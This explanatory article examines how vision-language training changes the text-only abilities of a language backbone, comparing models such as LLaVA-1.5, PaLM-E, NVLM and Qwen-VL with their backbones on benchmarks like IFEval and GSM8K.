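# How vision-language training alters the language representations of the pretrained backbone

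## How a language model becomes a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about scanned forms, as well as questions that involve no image. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text, attach a second network that processes images, and train the combination on images paired with text. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *NVLM*, mention models trained on both text and images from the start, but see no clear evidence that these do better at vision-language tasks.

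Researchers call the inherited language model the backbone. It learned its abilities, such as arithmetic and answering in Thai, from text alone. Vision-language training, meaning all training on image-text data after the two networks are joined, usually changes the weights that hold these abilities. This could cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability through training on new data, but it could also leave the abilities unchanged or improve them. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing which weights the training changes and how the network processes a question.

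### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 is an open vision-language model with a simple design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from three parts. The vision encoder is CLIP, which had already been trained to match pictures with captions. The backbone is Vicuna v1.5, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 2. The connector is a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the backbone can take as input.

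Suppose a user supplies a picture of a man in a yellow shirt and asks what colour the shirt is. The encoder cuts the picture, 336 pixels on each side, into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one vector of features for each patch, 576 in all. The question takes a different route. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the backbone looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each token. The connector has to bring the two together. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, had used a single matrix for this in the original LLaVA:

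$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ is the patch features, and $H_v$ is a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a word embedding. LLaVA-1.5 uses two matrices with a non-linear function between them. Either way, the backbone receives the image vectors and the embeddings of the question as a single sequence and runs the same layers over both. Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) plotted the two kinds of vectors together in *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* and found that the image vectors formed a separate cluster from the text of any language, despite having the same length as word embeddings.

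The backbone is a stack of layers. It holds one vector per token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores that token and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from their hidden states. A feed-forward neuron processes one token at a time. It activates when the hidden state matches a learned pattern, and adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation. After the last layer comes the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final hidden state gives each candidate next token a score. The model picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

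### The two stages of LLaVA-1.5

The first stage trains only the connector, on 558,000 captioned images. The encoder and the backbone stay frozen, meaning their weights don't change. Dai and colleagues give the usual reason for this, which is that the connector starts from random weights, and training the backbone alongside it at this stage would disrupt what the backbone has already learned. *Visual Instruction Tuning* describes the same step as training an image tokeniser that suits a fixed language model.

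At the end of this stage, Vicuna's weights are unchanged, but the combined model already answers questions about pictures. The yellow shirt example comes from a test that Liu and colleagues ran on this partly trained model. It answered the plain question in a full sentence, and answered with the single word "Yellow" when the prompt asked for one word or a phrase.

The second stage trains the connector and the whole backbone on 665,000 instruction examples, most of them questions and answers about images, while the encoder stays frozen. LLaVA-1.5 follows the objective used in both stages of the original LLaVA, which is to raise the probability of the target answer $X_a$, token by token, given the image and the instruction.

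$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i}\right)$$

The stages differ in $\theta$, the set of weights that training may change. In the first stage $\theta$ contains only the connector's weights, and in the second it also contains $\phi$, the weights of the backbone.

Nothing in this formula rewards the backbone for keeping what it had already learned, so only the choice of examples can do that. About 40,000 of the 665,000 examples, or 6%, are text-only conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. About 310,000, nearly half, ask for a single word, a short phrase or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Hinck and colleagues put the share of English in LLaVA's training examples above 99%. Training therefore mostly rewards short English answers to questions about pictures. Although the updates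 are small and fairly few, they can change every weight in Vicuna. One pass through the data in batches of 128 makes about 5,200 updates, at a learning rate fifty times lower than in the first stage.

One reason to train the backbone is that a connector has little capacity. Dai and colleagues hold that good results on vision-language tasks require unfreezing the language model in the second stage. Liu and colleagues make a similar case from InstructBLIP, an earlier model whose developers tuned only the connecting module on instructions. When asked whether a picture was unusual and to explain in detail, InstructBLIP answered "yes". Liu and colleagues attribute this to the connecting module, which alone had to control the length of the backbone's replies and may have been too small to do so.

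Newer recipes use more data and often more stages, but they still train the backbone. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) describes training the encoder, connector and backbone together as modern practice, though its own experiments begin with a connector stage on 558,000 captions. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) examined five released models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision families, and all five had backbones that were updated during vision-language training.

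### Frozen backbones and cross-attention

The main alternative goes back to Flamingo, a DeepMind model of 2022. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, kept the language model frozen throughout and never put image vectors into its input sequence. They inserted new blocks between the existing layers. In each block the text tokens read from the image features through cross-attention, a form of attention in which the queries come from one sequence and the material to read comes from another. With $h$ for the text hidden states and $Z$ for the image features, a block does this:

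$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{CrossAttention}(h, Z), \qquad h'' = h' + \tanh(\beta)\cdot \text{FeedForward}(h')$$

The gates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers that start at 0. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the new blocks add nothing at first, and the model's output is identical to that of the pretrained language model. Training then opens the gates to the extent that the image helps predict the text.

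Developers can choose where the image enters the model independently of whether they train the backbone. LLaVA's first stage puts image vectors in the input sequence and keeps the backbone frozen, while Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained a cross-attention model with all backbone weights trainable. They also tested a third arrangement, which feeds image features into the backbone's existing attention layers as extra positions to attend to, without adding new blocks. Freezing the backbone lowers performance on visual tasks, by an amount Dai and colleagues call moderate for their cross-attention model. This partly explains why most developers train the backbone despite the risk to it.

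### What the frozen case proves

When a VLM with a frozen backbone receives a prompt with no image, its hidden states and next-token probabilities must exactly match those of the original language model, provided that the prompt and numerical precision are also the same. No benchmark is needed to establish this, because the token embeddings and backbone weights are unchanged. Each layer therefore receives the same vectors as in the original model and returns the same hidden states, all the way up to the output matrix.

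Freezing the weights guarantees that the language model processes text-only prompts as before only if no new module acts on the text. Low-rank adapters violate this condition because they are small trainable matrices that run beside the frozen ones and add their output to the result, with or without an image. Flamingo's blocks can violate it too, because their feed-forward part takes the text hidden states as input and would still add to them in a prompt without pictures. Dai and colleagues' remedy is to switch the blocks' gates off for text-only use, which restores the guarantee.

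When image vectors precede the question in the input to a frozen language model, the text tokens attend to them, so the tokens' hidden states change from the first layer onwards and the answer may change too. Because the weights stay fixed, any change that appears only when an image is present comes from the input.

When training updates the backbone, a change in the model's behavior can come from the new weights, the image input, or both, so an experiment has to hold one of them fixed. Giving the original and trained models the same text isolates the effect of the weights. Hinck and colleagues instead isolated the effect of the image by changing only the input to each trained model. They replaced each picture with a written description and found that most of the LLaVA-style models they tested replied in a language other than the user's more often when given the picture, so the image triggers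 the switch. This doesn't establish whether the second training stage made Vicuna prone to switching. The natural comparison would be with the model after the first stage, which takes images but still has the original backbone.

The effects of changed weights and a missing image are easy to confuse. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA does consistently worse than Vicuna on text-only exam and science questions. The paper treats this as a failure to fall back on the language backbone, caused by the way a VLM runs without an image. But the second stage of training changed Vicuna's weights, so LLaVA no longer contains the original backbone. The new weights could explain the lower scores whether or not the missing image plays a part.

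### Three meanings of "altered"

A claim that vision-language training altered a backbone may refer to its answers, its hidden states, or the components that compute them. One of these can change while another stays the same, as we can see in a toy model. Suppose the model is asked whether a cat is an animal. Its hidden state is a vector of two numbers, the sum of the outputs of two attention heads, and its output matrix has one row for "yes" and one for "no". The score of each word is the dot product of its row with the hidden state.

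| Model | Head A adds | Head B adds | Hidden state | "Yes" row | "No" row | Scores (yes, no) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2, 1 | yes |
| Different answer | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 2, 3 | no |
| Different hidden state | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2, 1 | yes |
| Different component | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2, 1 | yes |

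In the second row, the hidden state is intact, but the model gets the question wrong because the output matrix has changed. In the third, the two coordinates have swapped and the output matrix has swapped with them, so comparing raw hidden states would show a large difference even though the user sees none. In the last row, both the answers and the hidden states match the original's, so only an intervention can reveal the change. Deleting head A ruins the original model but has no effect on the new one.

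Each kind of change therefore needs its own method: benchmark scores for answers, similarity measures for hidden states, and interventions such as activation patching (copying an internal activation from one run into another) for components. In real models, too, one of these can change while another barely does. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found that VLMs usually beat their text-only counterparts on written questions that depend on knowing, say, that a dog is a mammal. Yet the two models' output matrices arranged such concepts in almost the same way.

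### The matched pair and its weakness

The standard design in this field, used by Qin and colleagues, gives the same text to a matched pair: a VLM and the text-only model that its developers report as its starting point. It requires no training and applies to any model with public weights. Qin and colleagues assembled seven such pairs, including Vicuna with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its vision-language version. Choi and colleagues make the two models in each pair more alike by extracting the VLM's language backbone and running it as an ordinary language model.

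Its trouble is the word "report". Companies release a few checkpoints out of many, and the public text-only model may not be the one from which the VLM grew. Write $S$ for a score on some text test. The gap that a matched pair measures then splits in two:

$$S_{\text{VLM}} - S_{\text{ref}} = \left(S_{\text{VLM}} - S_{\text{start}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of all training after the true starting point. The second is the difference between that starting point and the public reference model, which is zero only if the two perform equally well on the test. In a hypothetical example, if the reference scores 71, the unreleased starting checkpoint 65 and the VLM 62, the VLM trails the reference by 9 points, but later training caused only 3 of them. The comparison is most likely to mislead when the VLM began from a raw pretrained model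 and the reference is the chat version. The VLM's developers then taught it to follow instructions separately, so a test of instruction-following would compare the two sets of instruction training as much as it measures the effect of images.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their reference model is a comparison point and need not be the immediate predecessor. Their list suggests that a shared reference can hide a lot about how each model was trained. They compare both Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 with Qwen3-8B, and on the same instruction-following test one trails it by 5.4 points and the other by 1.8. The reference is the same, so the difference must come from what the two developers did, and both used reinforcement learning as well as training on images.

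LLaVA-1.5 is a cleaner case because Liu and colleagues name Vicuna v1.5 as the model they trained and list the data they used, so the second bracket is zero. The remainder is still a mixture, because the 40,000 text-only chats in the second stage come from ShareGPT, which Vicuna's developers had also used to make it a chat model. The backbone was therefore trained again on part of its old material while it was being trained on images, and any loss in its text scores occurred despite that.

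## Text-only scores of released models against their backbones

PaLM-E, like LLaVA-1.5, has a known starting point. Google built the model, which plans a robot's actions from camera images, in 2023 by adding vision encoders to three sizes of its own language model, PaLM. *PaLM-E* (2023) compares each version with the PaLM model it was built from on 21 text benchmarks, so the whole difference in scores must come from training after the vision encoder was added.

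On the four benchmarks that require the model to generate an answer, the smallest version's average fell from 32.4 to 4.1, a relative loss of 87.3%. The middle version's average fell from 47.8 to 18.4 (61.6%), and the largest version's from 53.8 to 51.7 (3.8%). The averages on the other 17 benchmarks, which test understanding mostly through multiple-choice questions, changed much less, by −15.0%, −4.3% and +0.4% respectively.

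*PaLM-E* concludes that forgetting shrinks considerably with scale. But the middle version lost 29.4 points on generation tasks, slightly more than the smallest version's 28.3, so the trend depends heavily on the largest, whose backbone has 540 billion parameters. Even that version scored 74.6 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 81.4 for its backbone. Plain text made up only 0.5% of the training mixture, so little of the training helped preserve the backbone's language abilities. Versions with a frozen PaLM kept its scores.

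The smallest version retained some of its ability in English. It still chose the right ending for 68.7% of short stories, down from 78.7%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Three of the four generation tests accept only an exact match with the expected answer, so a model trained on captions and robot plans may lose points for correct answers phrased differently. The scores don't show how often that happened.

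By 2024 the losses in large open models were smaller but still noticeable. Dai and colleagues compared several of these models with their backbones on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school maths word problems), MATH (harder maths problems) and HumanEval (short programs that must run correctly). The changes, in points, were as follows.

| VLM | Text-only backbone | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Average |
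|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-1.5 40B | Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B | −2.2 | −11.1 | −5.0 | −9.2 | −6.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | −1.7 | −1.2 | −10.5 | −11.6 | −6.3 |
| InternVL-2-Llama3-76B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −3.5 | −5.9 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −7.1 |
| NVLM-D 72B | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | −0.3 | +1.8 | +13.4 | +2.4 | +4.3 |
| NVLM-X 72B | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | −0.9 | +0.7 | +10.9 | −0.8 | +2.5 |
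| NVLM-H 72B | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | −1.9 | +0.4 | +11.7 | +0.6 | +2.7 |

(Dai and colleagues give InternVL-2's average loss as 6.7 points in one place and 6.9 in another, but its four task scores work out at 7.1.)

Dai and colleagues developed the three NVLM models. NVLM-D and LLaVA-OneVision share a backbone, yet their averages differ by 10.6 points, so training a backbone on images doesn't have to lower its text scores. Dai and colleagues credit the quality of their text data and the large amount of maths in their image data. The training data for LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL also included text-only examples, but Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to improve the answers in theirs, and took many of the examples from collections of maths and code problems.

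Nearly all of the gain comes from MATH. Without it, NVLM-D's average gain falls to 1.3 points, and NVLM-X and NVLM-H average 0.3 points below their backbone. Extra maths training can raise an average while other abilities decline, so these results show that a developer can offset losses, but they don't show that no losses occurred.

### Six released models on nine text tests

In 2026 Choi and colleagues compared smaller models on more kinds of test. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B with Qwen3-8B; Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; and LLaVA-OneVision-7B with Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They treated a sixth pair, Molmo2-O-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, as a separate control because their attention layers normalise inputs differently.

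To test each VLM's language module alone, Choi and colleagues copied its weights into the text-only architecture of the same family. They kept the VLM's own input embeddings and output matrix, since training may have changed those too. They confirmed on a sample of text that the extracted model gave the same next-token scores as the language module inside the VLM. Both models in a pair could then run in the same test software, with the same chat formatting and no worked examples in the prompt.

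The table gives each VLM's score minus its reference's, in points. Choi and colleagues did not run MMLU-Pro or RULER on Molmo2-O, and they give no MBPP result for it.

| Test | Task | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo2-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | +1.6 | +3.0 | −2.1 | +3.0 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | +6.0 | +7.6 | −1.2 | +4.5 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
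| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | −3.4 | +0.6 | −7.4 | −0.2 | −3.2 | |
| MBPP | Short programs | +7.6 | −2.4 | +14.2 | +21.4 | −4.4 | |
| RULER | Finding facts in long texts | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −6.0 | |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | −5.4 | −1.8 | −9.6 | −8.9 | −7.9 | −18.7 |
| EQ-Bench | Rating emotions in a dialogue | −2.4 | −0.8 | −11.2 | −10.3 | −8.6 | −64.6 |
| GSM8K | Maths problems with written working | −2.1 | −1.5 | −14.3 | −12.5 | −11.9 | −42.7 |
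| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science with written working | −1.9 | −0.6 | −9.8 | −7.1 | −8.4 | −10.6 |

Molmo2-O's GPQA figure comes from running it and its reference model under the same conditions. Choi and colleagues' main table instead shows a loss of 19.7 points because it uses the reference model's published score.

All six models scored lower than their backbones on each of the last four tests. Choi and colleagues call these tasks format-sensitive because the grader accepts only answers in an exact format. No model lost more than 2.3 points on MMLU or BoolQ, and several gained, much as Qin and colleagues' VLMs gained on taxonomic questions. The coding results are inconsistent. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 gained 14.2 and 21.4 points on MBPP, whereas all three models from other developers in Dai and colleagues' comparison lost 9 to 12 points on HumanEval.

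### Prompts lost and gained

IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as writing a minimum number of words or using no commas. A reply passes only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt. Choi and colleagues sorted the prompts by which of the two models in a pair passed them.

| VLM | Both pass | Lost | Gained | Both fail | Net loss | Lost, as share of reference's passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
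| InternVL3.5 | 407 | 43 | 33 | 58 | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 394 | 56 | 27 | 64 | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 195 | 83 | 40 | 223 | 7.9% | 29.9% |
| InternVL3 | 294 | 96 | 48 | 103 | 8.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 299 | 91 | 39 | 112 | 9.6% | 23.3% |
| Molmo2-O | 317 | 126 | 25 | 73 | 18.7% | 28.4% |

Take Qwen2.5-VL. Its text-only reference passed 299 + 91 = 390 prompts, or 72.1%, and the VLM's backbone passed 299 + 39 = 338, or 62.5%. The net loss is

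$$\frac{91 - 39}{541} = \frac{52}{541} \approx 9.6\%.$$

But the outcome changed on 91 + 39 = 130 prompts, or 24% of the test. The new model fails 91 prompts that the older model handled, nearly one in four of them, and handles 39 that the older model didn't.

Ranking the models by net loss can also mislead. InternVL3 lost more prompts than Qwen2.5-VL but has a smaller net loss because it gained more. LLaVA-OneVision has a smaller net loss than either, but it lost the largest share of the prompts its reference passed, larger even than Molmo2-O's share. Its reference passed only 278 prompts, so it had fewer to lose.

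The counts also help separate a real decline from chance. If two models were equally good at following instructions, each changed prompt would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the difference between losses and gains would typically be about the square root of their sum. For InternVL3.5, that is √76, or about 9 prompts. The observed difference is 10, so chance alone could explain its 1.8-point gap. For Qwen2.5-VL, the square root is about 11 and the observed difference is 52, which is far too large to be due to chance.

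Some turnover is probably normal between any two versions of a model. Choi and colleagues give these counts only for VLMs, so we can't tell how many of Qwen2.5-VL's 130 changes would also have occurred after a round of text-only training.

### Output rules and strict grading

Format-sensitive tasks may fall further simply because a long reply offers many chances to break a rule. Suppose a reply has 200 places where a comma could go, and a model told to use none avoids it at each place with probability 0.999. If the slips are independent, it passes with probability

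$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

If training lowers the probability at each place by one in a thousand, to 0.998, the pass rate drops by 15 points, to 0.67. MMLU and BoolQ are much less sensitive to this kind of error. Their test software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything, and a small shift matters only if it puts a different answer first.

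This example fits some of the failures well. Among the 91 prompts that Qwen2.5-VL lost, Choi and colleagues counted 28 broken punctuation rules, mostly bans on commas. InternVL3, which has the same reference, broke 21. Qwen3-VL broke only 3 and failed most often on prompts that ask for the request to be repeated or for two separate responses. Molmo2-O failed most often on layout, such as the number of sections or bullet points. Other replies were incomplete. One essay stopped short of the required 1,200 words, and another reply cut the required phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer".

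Strict grading makes such changes look larger, so a 9.6-point loss on IFEval doesn't mean the model has lost a tenth of its command of language. The changes are still real, and a user who asked for no commas and got one has reason to complain, even if the rest of the reply is excellent.

Strict grading explains less on GSM8K and GPQA. Choi and colleagues class both as format-sensitive because the grader has to find a final answer in the model's written working. But the scores they report use flexible extraction, which doesn't require the answer to appear in one prescribed phrase, and Qwen2.5-VL still fell by 14.3 points on GSM8K. Either worse reasoning or working that breaks off before reaching an answer could cause this, and the "format-sensitive" label doesn't distinguish between them.

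Choi and colleagues address the objection that their contrast merely reflects the difference between multiple-choice and free-writing tests. They point out that GPQA is multiple choice but fell by 7.1 to 9.8 points in the three models with Qwen2 or Qwen2.5 references, while GSM8K requires free writing but fell by no more than 2.1 points in the two models compared with Qwen3-8B. The GPQA result is weak evidence against the objection, because the model must write out its reasoning before it gives a letter. The GSM8K result does show that scores on written answers need not fall much, but they could still be more likely to fall than scores on multiple-choice tests. Giving a vision-language model and its backbone the same MMLU questions twice, scored once by probabilities and once by written answers, would separate what a model knows from how it has to express it.

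Grading can also inflate a gain. In another comparison, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B scored 27.5 points higher on GSM8K than Qwen3-1.7B. Training on images is unlikely to have taught a small model that much arithmetic. More likely causes are better instruction data and a grader that handles Qwen3-1.7B's replies poorly. The large gains on MBPP warrant the same caution.

Evidence from models that write no replies suggests that output rules don't fully explain the lower text-only scores. Qwen3-VL-Embedding turns texts and images into vectors for search, so strict parsing of wording or layout can't lower its scores. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports that it does slightly worse on text-only tasks than text-only Qwen3 embedding models of similar size. The two series were also trained differently as embedding models, which could account for a small gap.

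Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to vision-language training, which they say disturbs the attention sink, an early token position that receives a large share of a model's attention whichever token is there.

### A text-only model with further training

Any further training might damage a chat model, even without images. Choi and colleagues checked for this by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, Qwen's text-only release for very long inputs, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same reference they had used for Qwen2.5-VL.

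The long-input model, a text-only release, matched the reference on IFEval, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 9.6 points lower. On GSM8K, the long-input model gained 5.5 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3. The long-input model lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench and 4.0 on GPQA, compared with 11.2 and 9.8 for Qwen2.5-VL. Its GPQA loss was about two-fifths as large as Qwen2.5-VL's, but on a test of 198 questions, 4.0 points is only eight answers.

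The comparison holds the model family, size, reference and test conditions fixed. It shows that later releases in the Qwen2.5 family don't always follow instructions less well than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But apart from images, the two releases also had different training data, probably in different amounts, and separate instruction training, and they may have started from different checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues also measured how far each model's late-layer query and key matrices, which determine where each token attends, had moved from the reference. The change in Qwen2.5-VL was typically 4.4 times as large as in the other model for queries and 3.7 times as large for keys. Images may have caused the larger change, but so may longer or more aggressive training, and comparing two finished models can't separate these explanations. Images are a plausible cause of the loss, but how much of it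 they caused is unknown.

### Differences between sizes and developers

Choi and colleagues ran IFEval on eleven more VLMs, for a total of 17. All but one scored below their references; the exception, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, scored 1.7 points above. The largest loss was 22.7 points, for Idefics3-8B against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

These results give some support to the trend in *PaLM-E*, where larger models lost less. InternVL3 lost 12.2 points at 2B, 8.9 at 8B and 5.2 at 14B, and Ovis2, another open family, lost 17.9 points at 8B and 6.7 at 34B. However, the 2B, 4B and 8B Qwen3-VL models all lost between 5.0 and 5.4 points, despite the fourfold range in size.

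The developer's training methods matter at least as much. Ovis2-8B, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-8B are all compared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yet Ovis2-8B lost about twice as much as the other two. Three VLMs compared with Qwen3-8B lost only 1.8, 4.4 and 5.4 points. Qwen3-8B's text scores may be harder to degrade, but the VLMs built on it are also newer, and their developers had more experience of protecting text scores. Since 13 of the 17 pairs belong to the Qwen family, the panel provides little evidence about how other backbones compare.

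### Developers' claims of text parity

Developers now treat text scores as a target. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that a VLM should match or surpass its text-only counterpart on language benchmarks. It claims that the largest Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, surpasses its counterpart on most of them.

Choi and colleagues' results for the 8B version are less favourable. It beat Qwen3-8B on three of nine tests and trailed it on six, though by only 0.2 points on RULER. These results don't refute the Qwen team's claim, which is about a much larger model and different tests, and in which "most" allows for some losses. But they do mean that a claim about the largest model in a family shouldn't be extended to the smaller ones. The 30B model's small gain on IFEval, which Choi and colleagues measured independently, is evidence for the Qwen team's claim.

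The Qwen team took several steps to protect the model's language ability. It first trained only the connector, then trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens over three stages. All three included text-only data, and the team raised the share of text in the second. It also changed how it weighted examples. Averaging the loss within each example gives a long written answer the same weight as a one-word reply to a question about a picture. The team replaced this with a square-root rule, under which a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as a one-token answer.

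The final training stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded replies that met requirements on content, format and length, and penalised replies in a different language from the prompt's. IFEval checks similar behaviours. If training on images weakened these behaviours and reinforcement learning then restored them, the finished model would still match its counterpart. Equal scores therefore don't show how training on images affected the backbone.

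Claims of parity can also overstate a model's text ability. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that handles audio, images and text, and rates its text ability on par with that of text-only models of the same size. In the report's table, the instruction-tuned version scores 86.6 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected edition of MMLU, against 89.3 for its text-only counterpart, and 69.6 against 70.4 on GPQA. The 2.7-point gap on MMLU-Redux is larger than any MMLU loss among Choi and colleagues' six pairs, though it may not matter to most users.

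The claim is harder to check for a model trained on text and images from the start, because there may be no earlier text-only model to compare it with. Dai and colleagues include GPT-4o in their comparison and describe it as a single network trained end to end on both. They list no backbone for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and mark the change in text performance as unknown for all three. High text scores don't show whether training on images hurt performance, since the same model might have scored higher without them. To find out, a developer would have to train a second model on the same text without the images.

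## Training experiments that change one ingredient

Training a model twice, with and without images, is practical when the model is small. The earliest experiments of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which fills in hidden words instead of writing replies. Several groups had extended BERT to pictures by training it further on captioned images, and in 2021 Taichi Iki and Akiko Aizawa tested how five of these extensions had affected its English. All five started from BERT's weights and had the same training data and objectives, so only their architectures differed. According to *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (Amariucai and Warstadt, 2024), the original BERT beat the five extensions in nearly all cases on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

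The pictures or the captions might have caused this. Amariucai and Warstadt suspected the captions, which are short and formulaic compared with the books and Wikipedia articles BERT had learned from. In their own experiment, they paired images with passages from Wikipedia articles as well as captions, and kept training the models on ordinary text alongside. They also started every model from random weights, so there was no earlier ability to forget.

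They trained eight FLAVA models, once each, varying the amounts of text and images independently. FLAVA has one encoder for text, one for images and a third that combines the two. BLiMP, the second test in the table, measures how often a model picks the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test and amount of text | No images | 40,000 images | 400,000 images | 4 million images |
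|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE and SuperGLUE, 10 million words | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE, 100 million words | 70.4 | 69.2 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| BLiMP, 10 million words | 64.0 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| BLiMP, 100 million words | 71.3 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 70.9 |

Ten times as much text added 3 to 5 points on the first test and 6 to 9 on BLiMP. Adding images changed scores by at most about 1.5 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The three image models trained on 100 million words all scored lower on GLUE than their text-only counterpart. However, the text-only checkpoint that Amariucai and Warstadt picked had trained for 23,818 steps, while the image models' checkpoints had trained for 12,267 to 16,542, including steps spent on images. With one run per model, a gap this small could also be due to chance.

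The models did get steadily worse at one task, predicting hidden words in new text, as the number of training images increased, perhaps because the other objectives competed for capacity. The experiment provides little evidence about whether vision helps a model learn language, because these models barely learned to interpret images. They did no better than chance at picking the right caption for a picture from 1,000 options. The experiment is somewhat better evidence that images do little harm to grammar while text training continues.

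### Freezing or updating the backbone

Modern VLMs inherit far more language ability than BERT had, and the surest way to keep it is to freeze the backbone. Dai and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance on image tasks. They trained their cross-attention model, NVLM-X, at two sizes. In every version, they froze the backbone in the first stage of training, then either kept it frozen or updated it in the second.

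| Image test | 34B frozen | 34B updated | 72B frozen | 72B updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 51.6 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 57.4 |
| MathVista (maths with figures) | 51.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.4 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 73.2 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | 696 | 802 | 722 | 828 |

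Freezing the backbone barely lowers performance on photographs but lowers it considerably on charts, documents and other pictures that contain writing. On those tasks, the frozen 72B model does worse than the updated model half its size. A backbone trained only on text can apparently use image features that describe a scene without being updated, but needs updating to read a page from them.

The frozen version keeps its backbone's text scores because the backbone's weights don't change, and the updated 72B version ended 2.5 points above its backbone's scores on average. To support their claim that better text data made the difference, Dai and colleagues compare NVLM with LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL, but those models also differ from NVLM in their images and training schedules. Isolating the effect of the text data would require training NVLM on the same images without that text. Even that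 wouldn't fully separate the two kinds of data, because some of NVLM's image examples are pictures of written maths problems, including problems from GSM8K, and learning to solve them gives the backbone practice for the text test.

### Changing the share of text

In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) varied only the mixture of text and image examples used for instruction tuning. They built LLaVA-style models on the raw pretrained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained the connector on the usual 558,000 captions, and then updated the backbone on 186,000 instruction examples for every mixture. The text examples came from a collection of more than 1,600 written tasks, and the image examples from a collection of 187 visual tasks. With a batch size of 128, each mixture gives about 1,450 updates, on the same learning-rate schedule.

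The first row of the table shows each model after the connector stage. The backbone is still the original Llama at that stage, so this row is an exact reference on text. The 6% and 25% mixtures contain the same shares of text as LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1, another open VLM.

| Share of text examples | 3B, text average | 3B, image average | 8B, text average | 8B, image average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
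| Backbone not yet updated | 58.8 | 42.6 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| 0% | 55.1 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
| 6% | 58.7 | 57.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| 25% | 63.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 | 62.6 |
| 75% | 64.5 | 59.1 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| 100% | 64.9 | 47.0 | 72.1 | 52.6 |

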